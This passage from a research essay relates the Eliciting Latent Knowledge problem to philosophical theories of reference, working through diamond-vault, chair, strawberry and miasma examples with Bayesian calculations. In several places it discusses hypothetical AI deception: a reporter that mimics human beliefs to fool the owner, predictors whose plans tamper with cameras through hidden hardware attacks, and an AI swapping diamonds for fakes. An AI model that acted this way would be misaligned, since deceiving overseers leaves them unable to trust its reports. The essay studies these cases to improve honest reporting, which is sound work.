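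On this view, a perfect fake is not a diamond, even if no human test could distinguish the two. Putnam dismisses the objection that nobody could verify this, pointing out that there may be infinitely many binary stars whether or not anyone could check. A fake with a different structure would also behave differently from a diamond in some conditions, even if those conditions were beyond human reach. The predictor has tracked the atoms, so it can represent the difference. The direct translator should therefore answer "no" for both the perfect fake and the silicon carbide that the owner bought in good faith.

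The AI can use the same-nature rule to determine whether a stone is a diamond, but not whether it is the owner's diamond. If a thief swaps the owner's diamond for another stone with exactly the same structure, the rule correctly classifies the new stone as a diamond, even though the original is gone. Kripke makes the corresponding point about a wooden table. Another table, made from a different block of wood, could look just like it and stand in the same place, but it would not be that table. To know whether the owner's diamond is still there, the AI has to track that particular object through time.

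To apply the rule to "diamond", an AI needs all three inputs. The predictor has the facts about the vault. It may know little about the samples, because forecasting the footage does not require it to know which stones miners and jewellers have called diamonds. The owner may not know much about them either, so the AI cannot get this input by copying the human model. Then there is the right kind of sameness, and several candidates agree about the stones that people usually handle:

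| Object | Almost pure carbon | Carbon in the diamond lattice | The same lattice, formed underground | The same look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory-grown diamond | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Graphite | Yes | No | No | No |
| Perfect silicon carbide fake | No | No | No | Yes |

Every column gives the right answer for the mined diamond. Even with perfect knowledge of the four objects, the AI would not know which column people mean. It would also need to know something about people, such as what they use the word for and which contrasts matter to them. If they mean the lattice, the AI can finish the translation with a short search.

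### The standard objections

Raatikainen (2020), in *In Defense of Semantic Externalism*, collected the most common objections to externalism and replied to each.

Some critics reject the verdict on Twin Earth and say that in 1750 "water" was true of both H₂O and XYZ, because nobody had yet distinguished them. Raatikainen answers that the word's extension would then have changed when chemists discovered the composition of water, although it seems more natural to say that they learned something about the stuff people had been discussing all along. He also thinks the critics come close to denying that two substances could differ without any observable difference. That seems unfair, because a critic can accept that the liquids differ and still hold that one word covered both, as "jade" covers two minerals.

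Two other replies are better. The first is that Archimedes famously asked whether something that looked like gold really was gold. If "gold" had meant "whatever passes the current tests", he could not sensibly have wondered whether something might pass them all and still not be gold. The second comes from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who changed the thought experiment so that XYZ is poisonous and foul-tasting to people on Earth, and H₂O is to people on Twin Earth, while the two Oscars still have matching psychological states. It is then hard to believe that either Oscar's word "water" covers both liquids.

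Another objection is that Putnam did not fully understand the word "elm", so his case says little about meaning. Raatikainen replies that, by this standard, only experts understand everyday words. The objection is also beside the point, because the question is whether people can refer to things they only half understand. If Putnam asked what elm leaves look like, an answer about beech leaves would be wrong.

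Critics have also tried to put the causal chain into the description, suggesting that each speaker may take "water" to refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to their own use of the word. Both Oscars could accept this description, but it picks out H₂O for one and XYZ for the other. So what they share still does not determine what they refer to, which is all the externalist claimed.

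In a harder case, aliens secretly replace all the water on Earth with XYZ tonight. If the first naming fixed a word's reference permanently, "water" would still refer only to H₂O in a hundred years, though by then almost every use of the word would have been about XYZ. Raatikainen adopts Michael Devitt's answer, that people anchor a word to its referent again whenever they apply it to something in front of them. New anchors can then replace old ones, and the reference gradually shifts.

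This is plausible, but it has an awkward consequence for ELK. An AI that replaced the world's diamonds with silicon carbide could, after a few generations, truthfully tell people that their "diamonds" were safe. Under externalism, a question asked today would still refer to real diamonds even if usage later changed, but questions people asked after the change would refer to silicon carbide.

Any sample belongs to many kinds. One tiger is also a cat, a mammal, a predator and a striped animal, so pointing at it does not settle which of these kinds "tiger" refers to. Philosophers call this the qua problem. Raatikainen answers it with an account from P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher, in which people introduce a kind term using a range of samples, a range of contrasting cases and some properties that regularly occur together. They guess that one underlying property helps to cause all of these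 properties, and the term refers to whatever has that underlying property. If there is no such property, the term may fail to refer.

This narrows what "diamond" could refer to. If hardness is one of the properties and graphite is one of the contrasting cases, being carbon cannot by itself explain the hardness, because graphite is also carbon but is soft. The explanation needs the crystal lattice but not an underground origin, since laboratory-grown stones are as hard as mined ones. But the account works only because people have some description in mind when they first name something, and a buyer who cares about where a stone comes from may have a different one in mind.

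### Can a word's history fix its referent?

A recent dispute about language models concerns whether a word's history is enough to make it refer to something. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) ask whether a model trained only on text can use words that refer to things. They imagine ants whose trail happens to spell out "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student named Luke who texts the same sentence after reading it in a short article. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano. Luke knows no true facts about Peano's work, so Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference comes from the word's history rather than from his knowledge. Luke's use of "Peano" traces back to Peano, and perhaps a language model's does too, since it learned from text with the same history.

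They do not claim to have settled the matter. A model may not belong to a community of speakers in the right way, and it may lack even a minimal intention to use words as others do.

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), replies that a word's history does not in general determine its reference. He starts from the idea that explaining something means showing why it happened instead of something else. If we ask why John, and not José or Maryan, developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, it helps to learn that only John had untreated syphilis. Most untreated patients never develop paresis, but untreated syphilis is still a difference between John and the others.

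By the same standard, history explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, because people there learned and used the word around H₂O and never around XYZ. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen, since all the water they encountered also contained oxygen.

Ostertag considers whether experts could supply the missing difference. Chemists apply "water" to pure samples of H₂O and not to pure oxygen. But they also call impure drinking water "water", and their usage varies even in the laboratory. A chemist who needs a warm bath for a reaction will accept ordinary water, while one studying the effect of isotopes may need something more specific. Ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right class of expert uses, and history alone does not explain how they do that.

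This is a good argument against what Ostertag calls naïve externalism, the view that a word's history is enough to fix what it refers to. It doesn't refute Putnam's rule, because that rule also depends on what kind of sameness matters, and oxygen is not the same liquid as the samples. Ostertag is neutral about versions of externalism that include speakers' intentions. In the vault, the question is in the words of people who have such intentions, so the AI can look for what those words refer to even if its own words refer to nothing. But the history of "diamond" involves carbon as much as it involves diamonds, so an AI that knew the whole history and the position of every atom would still need to know which similarities the speakers cared about.

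Externalism leaves open which of the many causes of a word's use the word refers to, and how badly people can misdescribe a thing and still refer to it. It also leaves open whether ordinary speakers follow the same-nature rule, a question psychologists have tested, and whether anything can single out one referent at all. Putnam himself later used an argument from model theory to question whether anything can.

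## Which picture does the problem of eliciting latent knowledge assume?

Christiano and colleagues do not adopt a theory of meaning, and the failures they look for, such as an unreported theft, would count as failures on almost any theory. But Demski (2022), in *ELK Thought Dump*, describes semantics, or how meaning is ascribed, as the central problem of ELK. The 2021 work has passages that support each account of meaning, and its most externalist passage is a footnote to the sentence that best fits the latent-variable view.

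### Filling in the human's variables

Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator in terms of the human model. They expect each variable in that model to be a function of some of the predictor's variables. The direct translator applies these functions to assign a value to every human variable, then answers a question using the variables the human would have used. The values it assigns are what the person should believe, whereas the human simulator uses what the person would believe.

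On this description, as on the latent-variable view, a question is about variables in someone's model, and a correct answer gives the right values for those variables. Christiano and colleagues also call Wentworth's pointers problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification, their name for the part of ELK that involves working out how the predictor's model corresponds to the human's. This commits them only to the modest view, since Wentworth leaves open whether a given human variable corresponds to anything in the world.

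The strict view fits less well with what *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* says about improving the human model. One of its proposals is to search for changes to that model that would let people predict the footage better. Ideally, a change would add an understanding of transistors, say, and leave the meaning of "diamond" and "robber" alone. A footnote warns that the variables might formally survive but change in meaning, which would be as bad as losing them, or worse if nobody noticed.

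The strict view makes it hard to say what this warning is about. If a variable's role is its meaning, learning how a faulty transistor can corrupt a picture changes what a picture of a diamond is evidence for, and so changes the meaning of "diamond" a little. Every improvement would do some of the damage the footnote warns about. A defender could reply that only some of a variable's connections belong to its meaning, but would then have to say which ones. An externalist can say the change is harmless as long as "diamond" still refers to the same kind of stone.

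### Two correspondences

According to footnote 15, the predictor and the human both have models that make good predictions. Each model is supposed to predict well because of some real correspondence between it and reality. Direct translation should "effectively compose those two correspondences", going from the predictor's model to reality and from reality to the human's model.

Let f map a state s of the predictor to the state of the world that s represents, and let g map a state of the world to values of the human's variables. The direct translator then computes g(f(s)). In the vault example, s is a long list of numbers, f(s) might be a certain lump of carbon atoms moving along a road out of town, and g maps that to the value "inside a robber's pack".

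f gives the world as the predictor represents it. If the predictor confidently infers a theft that a guard in fact prevented, a faithful translator will report that the diamond is gone. That report is false, but the translation is correct, because the translator is meant to report what the AI has inferred. The disagreement about human concepts is mostly about g, which has to specify what "diamond" applies to in the world.

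Someone who held the strict view could leave out the world and directly match "diamond" in the human model to the part of the predictor's state that plays the same role. For most stones, this gives the same answer as going through the world. For the silicon carbide that the owner bought in good faith, direct matching gives "yes", while a g that follows Putnam's same-nature rule gives "no".

Footnote 15 therefore conflicts with the strict view, but it does not quite amount to externalism, because a descriptivist could accept it too, by taking g to pick out whatever best fits the owner's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues don't say what makes a correspondence the real one. They think a better philosophical account of this might be one way to approach ELK, though perhaps not a necessary one.

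The same idea, that both sides of a translation should concern the same part of the world, appears again among the approaches Christiano and colleagues found most promising. Suppose a reporter's answers fit together in the way people expect, so that a diamond in the room at one minute is usually still there at the next. One explanation is that the predictor and the human are "reasoning about the same underlying reality" and that the reporter has matched up the right parts of their models. But a human simulator's answers also fit together, because it searches for stories that meet human expectations. Once someone notices this search, the fit is no longer much evidence of a correct match.

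They work out one example in enough detail to show how g works. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in large blocks of the grid. From these counts they infer objects, such as the type they call D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. Each D corresponds to a precise pattern of live cells.

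The predictor in this example tracks the cells. The direct translator calculates how likely a D is to be at some place at some time by adding up the probabilities of all the cell histories in which the pattern is there at that time. It treats a question about an object as a question about a pattern that the person asking has never seen and could not describe. If unrelated cells switched on and off so that the counts looked exactly like a passing D, the human simulator would report a D, and the direct translator would not.

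An externalist would say much the same about "water" in 1750. Christiano and colleagues' example is easier, though, because they invented the world and could assume a dictionary from objects to patterns. But the dictionary does not obviously cover every word. The people in the example call things "active" when their size goes up and down at random, a catch-all category for counts that confuse them. Many different arrangements of cells could have that effect. Knowing the pattern behind D does not help decide which of them "active" refers to, or whether the word describes anything beyond the observers' confusion.

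### When does the predictor know?

A reporter fails at ELK only if the AI knew a better answer than the one it gave. Christiano and colleagues have no definition of knowledge, but they list features that together make a strong case that an AI gave answer A while knowing that A′ was better. In the vault example, A is "the diamond is there" and A′ is "the diamond is gone".

- The question is unambiguously about something out in the world, which they call Z. Here Z is the diamond's whereabouts.
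- A and A′ are very different answers.
- Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
- The AI can predict how people use the relevant words, including in hypothetical cases, and would answer correctly where the human could estimate Z, if it gained by doing so.
- Z matters to the task on which the AI trains, so that the best output depends on Z.
- Some feature of the AI's computation is robustly correlated with Z, and the AI performs better because of that correlation.
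- In the case at hand, and because of that same feature, the AI's outputs score much better than they would have if A had been the better answer.

The requirement of a real Z is the work's clearest statement that questions are about things outside anyone's model. Predicting how people talk would not by itself show what they are talking about. In 1750, people on Earth and Twin Earth used "water" in the same way, so perfectly predicting their conversations would not have shown which liquid either group meant.

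But Z also needs a place in the human model, because the human has to understand roughly how it affects what people observe. And the list relies on observable effects more than Putnam would. Suppose a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, and the camera shows the same picture it would have shown with the real diamond there. The AI's forecast then scores no better with the theft than without it, so the last item on the list seems to fail. The item can still hold if we compare the theft with a different alternative, such as one in which guards catch the thief in front of the camera. Christiano and colleagues allow some choice of alternative, and they do not offer the items as necessary conditions. For an externalist, however, the fake is not a diamond, even if its being fake never improved a forecast.

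### The replaced chair and the strawberry

Much of what Christiano and colleagues want to know is how an appearance came about. When people look safe on camera, the researchers want to know whether that is because the people are safe or because someone has, for example, pointed the camera at a moving picture, hired actors or built lifelike automata.

Their chair example shows how this works when the predictor has nothing like a chair in its model and describes the world as constantly changing fundamental fields. At 7:06 a person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The right answer is "yes", even though the AI may not represent any single object that lasted from 7:05 to 7:06. The person explains why the chair looks the same by supposing that it is the same chair, and this is a good explanation.

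Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with another chosen to look identical. It would be clearly wrong to answer that the same chair has been there all along and looks the same because nothing has happened to it, even if the person could never understand how the swap worked. In a third version, someone replaces the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could argue about whether the result is the same chair, and Christiano and colleagues don't much mind which side is right, but it is still wrong to say that nothing has happened to the chair.

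Both accounts of meaning apply here. The human model contributes the explanation that furniture stays as it is unless something happens to it. What happened in the room determines whether that explanation is true. So an AI could answer correctly without a view on what makes a chair the same chair over time, as long as it could tell which kinds of history the person's explanation allows.

The strawberry example concerns events further back in time. Someone asks an AI to make a strawberry from scratch and put it on a plate. Christiano and colleagues do not expect ELK to settle whether the result really is a strawberry, because it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. They would instead ask why it is like a strawberry. Normally the answer is that someone picked it from a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled it by methods that no human understands, the best available answer may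 be that the atoms came together at random or that something happened that the person cannot understand.

The AI might also have made a plant with the right DNA and picked the strawberry from that. We would then ask where the plant came from. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, the seed came from an earlier plant, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. That earliest plant was undoubtedly a strawberry plant.

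The chain ends at the same kind of ordinary sample that Putnam's rule starts from, but the test is different. Under Putnam's rule, a new thing must have the same nature as the samples, and if this means its chemistry or its DNA, a perfect copy passes. Christiano and colleagues require that it came from the samples in the usual way, so a copy fails. The two tests differ in the same way on laboratory-grown diamonds. A copy may be good enough for a dessert, but for safety its history seems the better test, since an owner would want to know that an AI had started assembling living things out of atoms.

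Asking about history does not remove the problem of reference, because "seed", "grow" and "pick" are human words too, and a predictor that tracks only fields has no variable for any of them.

### Can better evidence save the strict view?

On the strict view, the correct answer is the one someone would reach by applying the human model without error to all the evidence. That answer therefore depends on what "all the evidence" includes, as a version of the vault example with rarer thefts shows.

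The owner gives a probability of 0.99 that the diamond will be there in the morning. The camera always shows a diamond if it is there, and shows one with probability 0.01 if it isn't. In the morning the camera shows a diamond, so the probability that it is there is

0.99 × 1 / (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.01) = 0.99 / 0.9901 ≈ 0.9999.

In fact a thief has emptied the pedestal and fed the camera a false picture. The predictor has tracked every step and assigns the theft a probability close to 1. The owner has reasoned perfectly. If the footage is the only evidence, then on the strict view "yes" is the correct answer and an honest reporter is wrong.

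A defender would say that the owner needs more evidence. Suppose a scale in the pedestal reads zero. The owner thinks this happens with probability 0.0001 if the diamond is there and 0.99 if it isn't, and that the reading is independent of the camera given whether the diamond is there. The weights are now 0.99 × 1 × 0.0001 for the diamond being there and 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 for it being gone. Both equal 0.000099, so the probability that the diamond is there falls to exactly one half. One more independent instrument of the same quality would lead the owner to conclude, correctly, that the diamond is gone.

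| What the owner has to go on | Probability that the diamond is there |
|---|---|
| No observations | 0.99 |
| The camera shows a diamond | 0.9999 |
| The camera shows a diamond and the scale reads zero | 0.5 |
| As above, and a second instrument also finds nothing | 0.0001 |

The human model reaches the right answer in its own terms, which seems to support the strict view, but it can do so only if someone supplies the readings. A real scale is another sensor that some plan could defeat, so the owner needs the reading that a working scale would give if nobody had tampered with it. The predictor's state may determine that reading, but not under the name "weight on the pedestal", which is a human variable, just as "diamond" is. To supply the reading, someone must already have found the corresponding part of the predictor's state and translated it into human terms. The evidence was supposed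 to replace that translation.

In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski considers a proposal that would let the owner use the predictor's state directly. In this version of the strict view, the reporter would answer each question with the probability that perfect inference in the human model gives, conditional on a full record of the predictor's computation. Demski calls the proposal "a bit absurd" because it amounts to asking people with unlimited time to look at the predictor and see what they can figure out.

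He also says in its favour that if people could ever have good reason to prefer another reporter, this one would already have taken that reporter's advice into account. Any reporter that did even better would just be lucky, as far as people could ever tell.

Bayes' rule shows what the proposal demands. Write t for the record of the predictor's computation. After the owner has seen the picture, the odds that the diamond is there are 9,900 to 1, and the record changes them as follows:

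new odds = 9,900 × P(t | diamond there, picture) / P(t | diamond gone, picture).

An owner who doesn't know what the predictor's numbers mean will think the record equally likely whether the diamond is there or gone. The fraction is then 1, and the probability stays at 0.9999, even though the record contains everything the predictor worked out about the theft. To conclude that the diamond is probably gone, the owner needs a fraction below 1/9,900. To justify such a fraction, the owner must know which patterns of numbers go with missing diamonds, and someone who knows that can already translate the record.

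Demski reaches a similar conclusion about any shared point of view from which one might interpret an AI. Such a point of view would have to include the other ways an AI might divide up the world, along with the probabilities of human-readable events in each, so one would first have to solve an ontology translation problem. This does not refute the strict view, since one could stipulate an idealised human model that contains all the right probabilities. But that model would be very different from the one people have in their heads, and its extra contents are what ELK is meant to find.

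### Doing one's best with the human model

Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that applies the human model as well as possible, and they treat it as a failure. They raise it in response to one of their own proposals for better training data, in which a trusted person operates the vault, tries to deceive a second person who is watching, and then labels what really happened. Because the operator planned the deception, the labels can be right where the observer would be wrong.

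Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. The observer happens to check numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that copies the observer will get this case wrong, so training would penalise it.

But the operator and the observer have the same model of the world, and the observer only failed to think of weakness number 9. A reporter could match the operator's labels by checking all hundred weaknesses, or in general by doing the best inference it can in the human model. It would miss the operator's tampering only where the predictor had missed it too, and there the direct translator would also be wrong. So nothing in the training data would favour the direct translator.

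Then the AI finds an attack that no person could have thought of, because it exploits a fact about transistors based on physics that people do not know. The attack corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the tampering. The other reporter doesn't, because inference in the human model cannot find a mechanism that the model lacks. More data from human operators would not help, because an operator who set off this attack would probably do so by accident and would be as surprised as the observer.

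Another of their examples quantifies the error. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault intervenes. In general, there is a 1 per cent chance that the vault stops the robber and a 1 per cent chance that the sensors are tampered with so that all looks well. Some plans repeatedly access one memory location. People can notice this but see no significance in it. The predictor has learned that this access can corrupt the camera, and it assigns these plans a 49 per cent chance of tampering.

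The predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half the time. A reporter that adopts this forecast and then reasons in the human model will treat protection and tampering as equally good explanations of the safe-looking footage, so it will put the chance that the diamond is safe at about 25 per cent. The direct translator will put it at 1 per cent. People might notice that something is off, because under their own model the diamond should look safe only 2 per cent of the time. They could infer that the memory accesses either protect the diamond or help with tampering, but they couldn't tell which.

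People have the words for the right answer in both examples. The human model has a variable for whether the diamond is there, and it allows for a misleading camera. Christiano and colleagues point out that a person can easily understand that the diamond is not in the room, however sophisticated the tampering was. People can express the truth using their model, but they have no grounds for believing it. If the human model, used as well as possible, implies that the diamond is probably there, it is hard to see what the truth could consist of on the strict view.

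### A variable's value and its estimate

Wentworth would not accept 0.9999 as the right answer either, because it is the owner's estimate, and he separates a variable's true value from anyone's estimate of it. The reporter should convey the variable's value, which is "gone".

This is a good reply, but it works only on the modest view, because something other than the human model has to give the variable its value. A model's accuracy usually means how well it predicts what people see, and the owner did very well by that measure, giving a probability of 0.9901 to seeing a picture of a diamond. The accuracy that matters here is how well the model estimates variables that nobody sees. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks what this could mean if the variables may correspond to nothing in the world.

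The reply shares with externalism the idea that a fact about the vault makes the owner's belief false, but descriptivists accept that too. After the theft the pedestal is empty, so nothing there fits anybody's description of a diamond. We need Putnam's externalism only when something on the pedestal fits the description but is not a diamond, as with the silicon carbide. ELK's standard examples of theft and tampering therefore count against the strict view, but they do not decide between an externalist and a descriptivist version of the modest one.

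One passage in the 2021 work fits either version. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that thinks in terms of quarks, and a person who says they don't know which configuration of quarks a diamond is, only that it is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the Earth's mantle. The reporter would then look for a way of classifying configurations that agrees with these claims. A descriptivist would say that the claims give the meaning of "diamond". Kripke would say that they only fix what the word refers to, so a soft diamond would at least not be a contradiction. The reporter could carry out the same search on either reading, but the readings differ about what counts as a diamond when some of the claims turn out to be false.

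### Tracking a variable better than people do

Demski's answer is to let people use their own model to judge how well an AI tracks a variable they care about. The AI need not share that model, as long as its estimates are, according to the model, robustly correlated with the variable's true value. If the standard were instead agreement with people's own estimates, the AI could meet it by deceiving them.

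People can believe that someone else tracks a variable better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust this psychiatrist over themselves to judge how depressed somebody is. They have the concept of depression but don't assume their model of it is the best.

The same reasoning would help the owner of the vault. Suppose the owner believes that the reporter answers "gone" 99 times in 100 when the diamond is gone, and once in a million times when it is there. If the camera shows a diamond and the reporter answers "gone", the owner's probability that the diamond is there falls from 0.9999 to about 0.01. The owner needs only a justified belief about the reporter, with no variable for transistors or corrupted memory. So the owner can use the human model to reach the right answer even about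 an attack it cannot represent.

That belief is hard to justify. A good record in easy scenes is not enough, because a human simulator would have the same record. Demski himself warns in *ELK Thought Dump* against confusing a high correlation in training with a high correlation once the system is in use. His criterion describes what it means to trust a reporter for the right reason, but not how anyone could come to trust one that way.

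In the same essay, Demski connects tracking to the philosopher Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. On that account, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. Demski replaces the "would" with conditional probabilities. Suppose an AI sees someone push over the first domino in a row and is certain that nothing will interfere. It seems to know that the last domino will fall. But if someone held up the last domino, the AI would still expect it to fall, based on what it had seen, so on a causal reading of "would" it does not know. Conditional probabilities avoid this problem because a prediction based on the first domino is a reliable sign of what happens to the last.

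Demski turns this into a proposal about meaning: a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. The proposal is partly externalist because a belief's meaning depends on what the belief correlates with in the world. He concedes that it does not match how people ordinarily talk about meaning, because it ties each belief to many events with different probabilities. For example, a predictor state that tracks the diamond will usually also track, a little less closely, whether the camera shows one.

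Trusting the psychiatrist also resembles Putnam's division of linguistic labour. For Putnam, though, experts matter because they can recognise what the word refers to, and a beech is still a beech even if people trust a botanist who calls it an elm. Demski is less sure that there is always something to recognise. Since hidden variables may not objectively exist, he thinks it is up to people to say what would count as a more accurate model of those variables.

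That seems reasonable for depression but is harder to accept for the diamond. Suppose the owner has come to trust a reporter that is actually a persuasive human simulator. In the owner's model, the reporter's answers are closely correlated with where the diamond is, so the reporter meets the criterion as Demski states it, even though the pedestal is empty. Demski wanted to rule out an AI that only fools people. Someone can say that this reporter does so only by comparing its answers with what is in the vault, whatever the owner believes about either.

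## What is the correct answer when a human concept misdescribes something real?

People who had never heard of carbon still knew roughly what a diamond was, but other concepts have been further from the truth. For centuries European doctors blamed epidemics on miasma, a poisonous vapour thought to rise from swamps and rotting matter. Something real was making their patients ill, but it was not a vapour. An AI that knows about viruses and is asked about miasma has to answer using a word from a false theory.

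### Viruses and bad air

Christiano and colleagues briefly discuss an AI that believes viruses cause the flu and answers questions from people who believe miasma does. They would never count a wrong answer here as a compelling failure, because people's model of miasma has too little detail for statements about it to be unambiguous, and they regard choosing the right answer as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning. But their intuition is that if ten people fall ill at a party, and miasma is the only way people explain such a cluster, the AI should say that miasma was present. Something real produces these clusters and lets people make confident judgments about them, and the AI should call that thing miasma.

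Suppose people think that one house in ten contains miasma, and that ten guests will all fall ill together with probability 0.5 in a house with miasma and 0.001 in a house without it. When ten guests fall ill together, the weights are 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for miasma and 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 against it, so on their beliefs the probability of miasma is 0.05 / 0.0509, or about 0.98.

An externalist can also answer "yes", but for a reason unrelated to the 0.98. Under Putnam's same-nature rule, the samples are the earlier outbreaks that people blamed on miasma, and "miasma" refers to whatever normally caused them. If the flu virus did, then miasma was at the party, and people's beliefs about vapours are all mistaken beliefs about the virus.

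On the strict view, the answer depends on how much people find out. If they know only about the ten sick guests, it is "yes". But people also believe that miasma comes from decay. Suppose they think that only one in 10,000 houses with miasma has nothing rotten nearby, compared with half of the houses without it. If someone then searches the neighbourhood and finds nothing rotten, the weight for miasma becomes 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.000005 and the weight for no miasma becomes 0.0009 × 0.5 = 0.00045, so the probability of miasma drops to about 1 per cent. The strict answer is now "no" and the externalist one is "yes", the reverse of the silicon carbide case. They differ because an externalist allows people to be wrong about where miasma comes from, while the strict view treats the absence of rotting matter as evidence that there was no miasma.

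Someone with the modest view would look for something in the world that plays the same role as the variable in the human model. In that model, miasma explains why people who spent the evening in the same rooms fell ill together, and it predicts that others who use those rooms may fall ill too. A virus in the air fits much of this role but not all of it, because people who believe in miasma expect the sick to be harmless once they are in clean air, while people carrying a virus can still infect others there.

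That difference could lead to deaths. A host who hears only "yes, it was miasma" might send the ten patients to relatives in the hills for the good air, and the patients would infect the relatives. Christiano and colleagues do not require the AI to explain germs, so a bare "yes" would satisfy them. But a person can understand that the sick will infect whoever nurses them without knowing what a virus is, and a good reporter would add this.

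*Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* predicts that even an honest translation into the human model will lose some information. At the party, it would lose the structure of the virus, which the host doesn't need, but it might also lose the fact that the illness passes from person to person. The post assumes that the human model is rich enough for an intended translation to exist, which is doubtful when that model is based on miasma.

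### The poisoner

Now suppose someone gets the guest list and poisons all ten people. If the symptoms look the same, people will do the same calculation and again arrive at 0.98. But Christiano and colleagues think the AI should not call this miasma, because the poisoner has produced the usual pattern only "by coincidence".

A human simulator would call both cases miasma, because people see ten sick guests each time. A direct translator can treat the virus as miasma and the poison as something else. But to know whether it should, we need to know what "miasma" refers to.

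For an externalist, "miasma" does not refer to the poison, because poison did not cause the earlier outbreaks that people blamed on miasma. The answer depends on the word's history, not on anything about the party. If poisoners had caused half of those earlier outbreaks, "miasma" would be like "jade", which refers to two different minerals, and the poison might count as one of the two kinds of miasma.

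The strict view handles this case better than one might expect, because the human model includes poison as a possible cause of illness. If the evidence includes a reliable report of what the poisoner did, the guests' illness is no longer evidence of miasma, since the poison would have made all ten ill with or without it. The probability of miasma then returns to 0.1, so the strict answer is "probably not".

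This works only because people already have the concept of poison. If the killer had hidden a radioactive source in the ballroom at a time when nobody had heard of radiation, people could not have understood the report, and the probability would have stayed near 0.98. An externalist and someone with the modest view would both still say "no", because a source in the ballroom is unrelated to the clusters of illness that the variable normally explains.

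The host's decision depends on the answer, because someone who hears "miasma" will open the windows and leave a murderer at large. The host would do better to ask whether anybody harmed the guests on purpose, since the answer is "yes" whatever "miasma" refers to.

### Could "miasma" be an empty concept?

We now say that miasma never existed, and hardly anyone says that it exists and turned out to be germs. An externalist can agree, because externalism does not imply that every word refers to whatever causes people to use it.

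Unlike water, miasma was not something people could point at. They could point only at the illnesses it was meant to explain. On the simplest causal account, they introduced the word for whatever caused those illnesses, so it refers to something as long as the illnesses had a cause. In *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, Hao reviews the standard complaint that this makes reference too easy. By the same reasoning, "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would refer to oxygen. In *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (1992), Cummiskey concluded that only a theory combining causes with descriptions can explain how scientific terms fail to refer.

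Hao adapts an example from the philosopher Berent Enç to show why a cause alone is not enough. Smith finds his lettuces destroyed one morning and decides to call whatever did it "Snowwhite". The next morning he finds a broken teacup. He has no basis for saying whether Snowwhite broke it unless he has inferred something about the culprit, perhaps from teeth marks or footprints. Similarly, doctors who meant only "whatever made those people ill" would have no way to say at the next party whether poison counts.

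The philosopher Stathis Psillos proposed a rule that combines the two, which Hao takes as a starting point:

*A term refers to x if and only if x causes the phenomena and x fits D.*

D is a description of how x is supposed to cause the phenomena. For "miasma", the phenomena are clusters of illness, and the result depends on how much D includes:

- If D is "something in the air of a place that sickens those who breathe it", the flu virus fits, since people can catch it from the air. The bacterium that causes cholera, another disease that doctors blamed on miasma, does not fit, because it spreads mainly through water.
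- If D also includes "a vapour that rises from rotting matter", nothing fits, and "miasma" is an empty concept.

Psillos considers the size of D the most serious problem for his rule. He trusts scientists to use enough description to single out a referent, but not so much that nothing fits the description according to the next theory. Hao doubts that scientists are so careful. For example, early researchers firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times, which quantum mechanics contradicts.

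Hao would instead tie the description to particular circumstances. A cloud chamber is a device in which charged particles leave visible tracks. Its measurements are so coarse that researchers can correctly describe the electrons inside it as having definite positions and momenta. The early researchers needed to know how to build a cloud chamber, not where their theory would break down, and a chamber built to their instructions still detects electrons. Similarly, Joseph Priestley referred to oxygen when he described the gas he had made in 1774, though he explained its effects by its lack of phlogiston.

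Miasma does fairly well by this standard if we consider only the party, because breathing the air in a room with an infected guest really did make people ill. But doctors never had the control over miasma that Priestley had over his gas, which he could make whenever he liked. When draining a swamp did prevent disease, it was often because the mosquitoes that carry malaria had lost their breeding ground. So the word was applied in different places to diseases caused by a virus, a bacterium and a parasite. In Christiano and colleagues' imaginary case, where "miasma" is just what people call the cause of the flu, I expect most externalists would say that it refers to the virus. For the word as people actually used it, it seems at least as reasonable to say that it refers to nothing.

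Hao describes Putnam's test for such cases, which gives speakers the benefit of the doubt and assumes that they would accept reasonable corrections to their descriptions. Niels Bohr described the electron wrongly at first, but he would have accepted a better description, and later did, so he had been referring to electrons all along. Applied to miasma, the test is whether believers who learned about the virus would say "so that is what miasma is" or "so there is no miasma". An AI that predicts people well could often tell which they would say. Hao objects that Putnam gives no criterion for a reasonable correction. A reporter faces a further difficulty, because what people say may depend on how someone tells them about the virus.

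Formal definitions of ELK leave this question open. Ward, Rapoport and colleagues (2026) formalize ELK with causal influence diagrams, graphs of how an agent's decisions and its environment affect one another. They define a latent variable as any variable in the environment that is hidden from the human. The virus is such a variable, but whoever draws the diagram must first decide whether it is the one people are asking about.

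### One word for two masses

A word can also have too many candidates. In Newton's physics, every body has a mass that stays the same at any speed, and multiplying this mass by the body's velocity gives its momentum. According to relativity, no quantity does both. A body's rest mass, m, stays the same at any speed. Its relativistic mass is

M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. M times the velocity gives the momentum, but M grows as the body speeds up.

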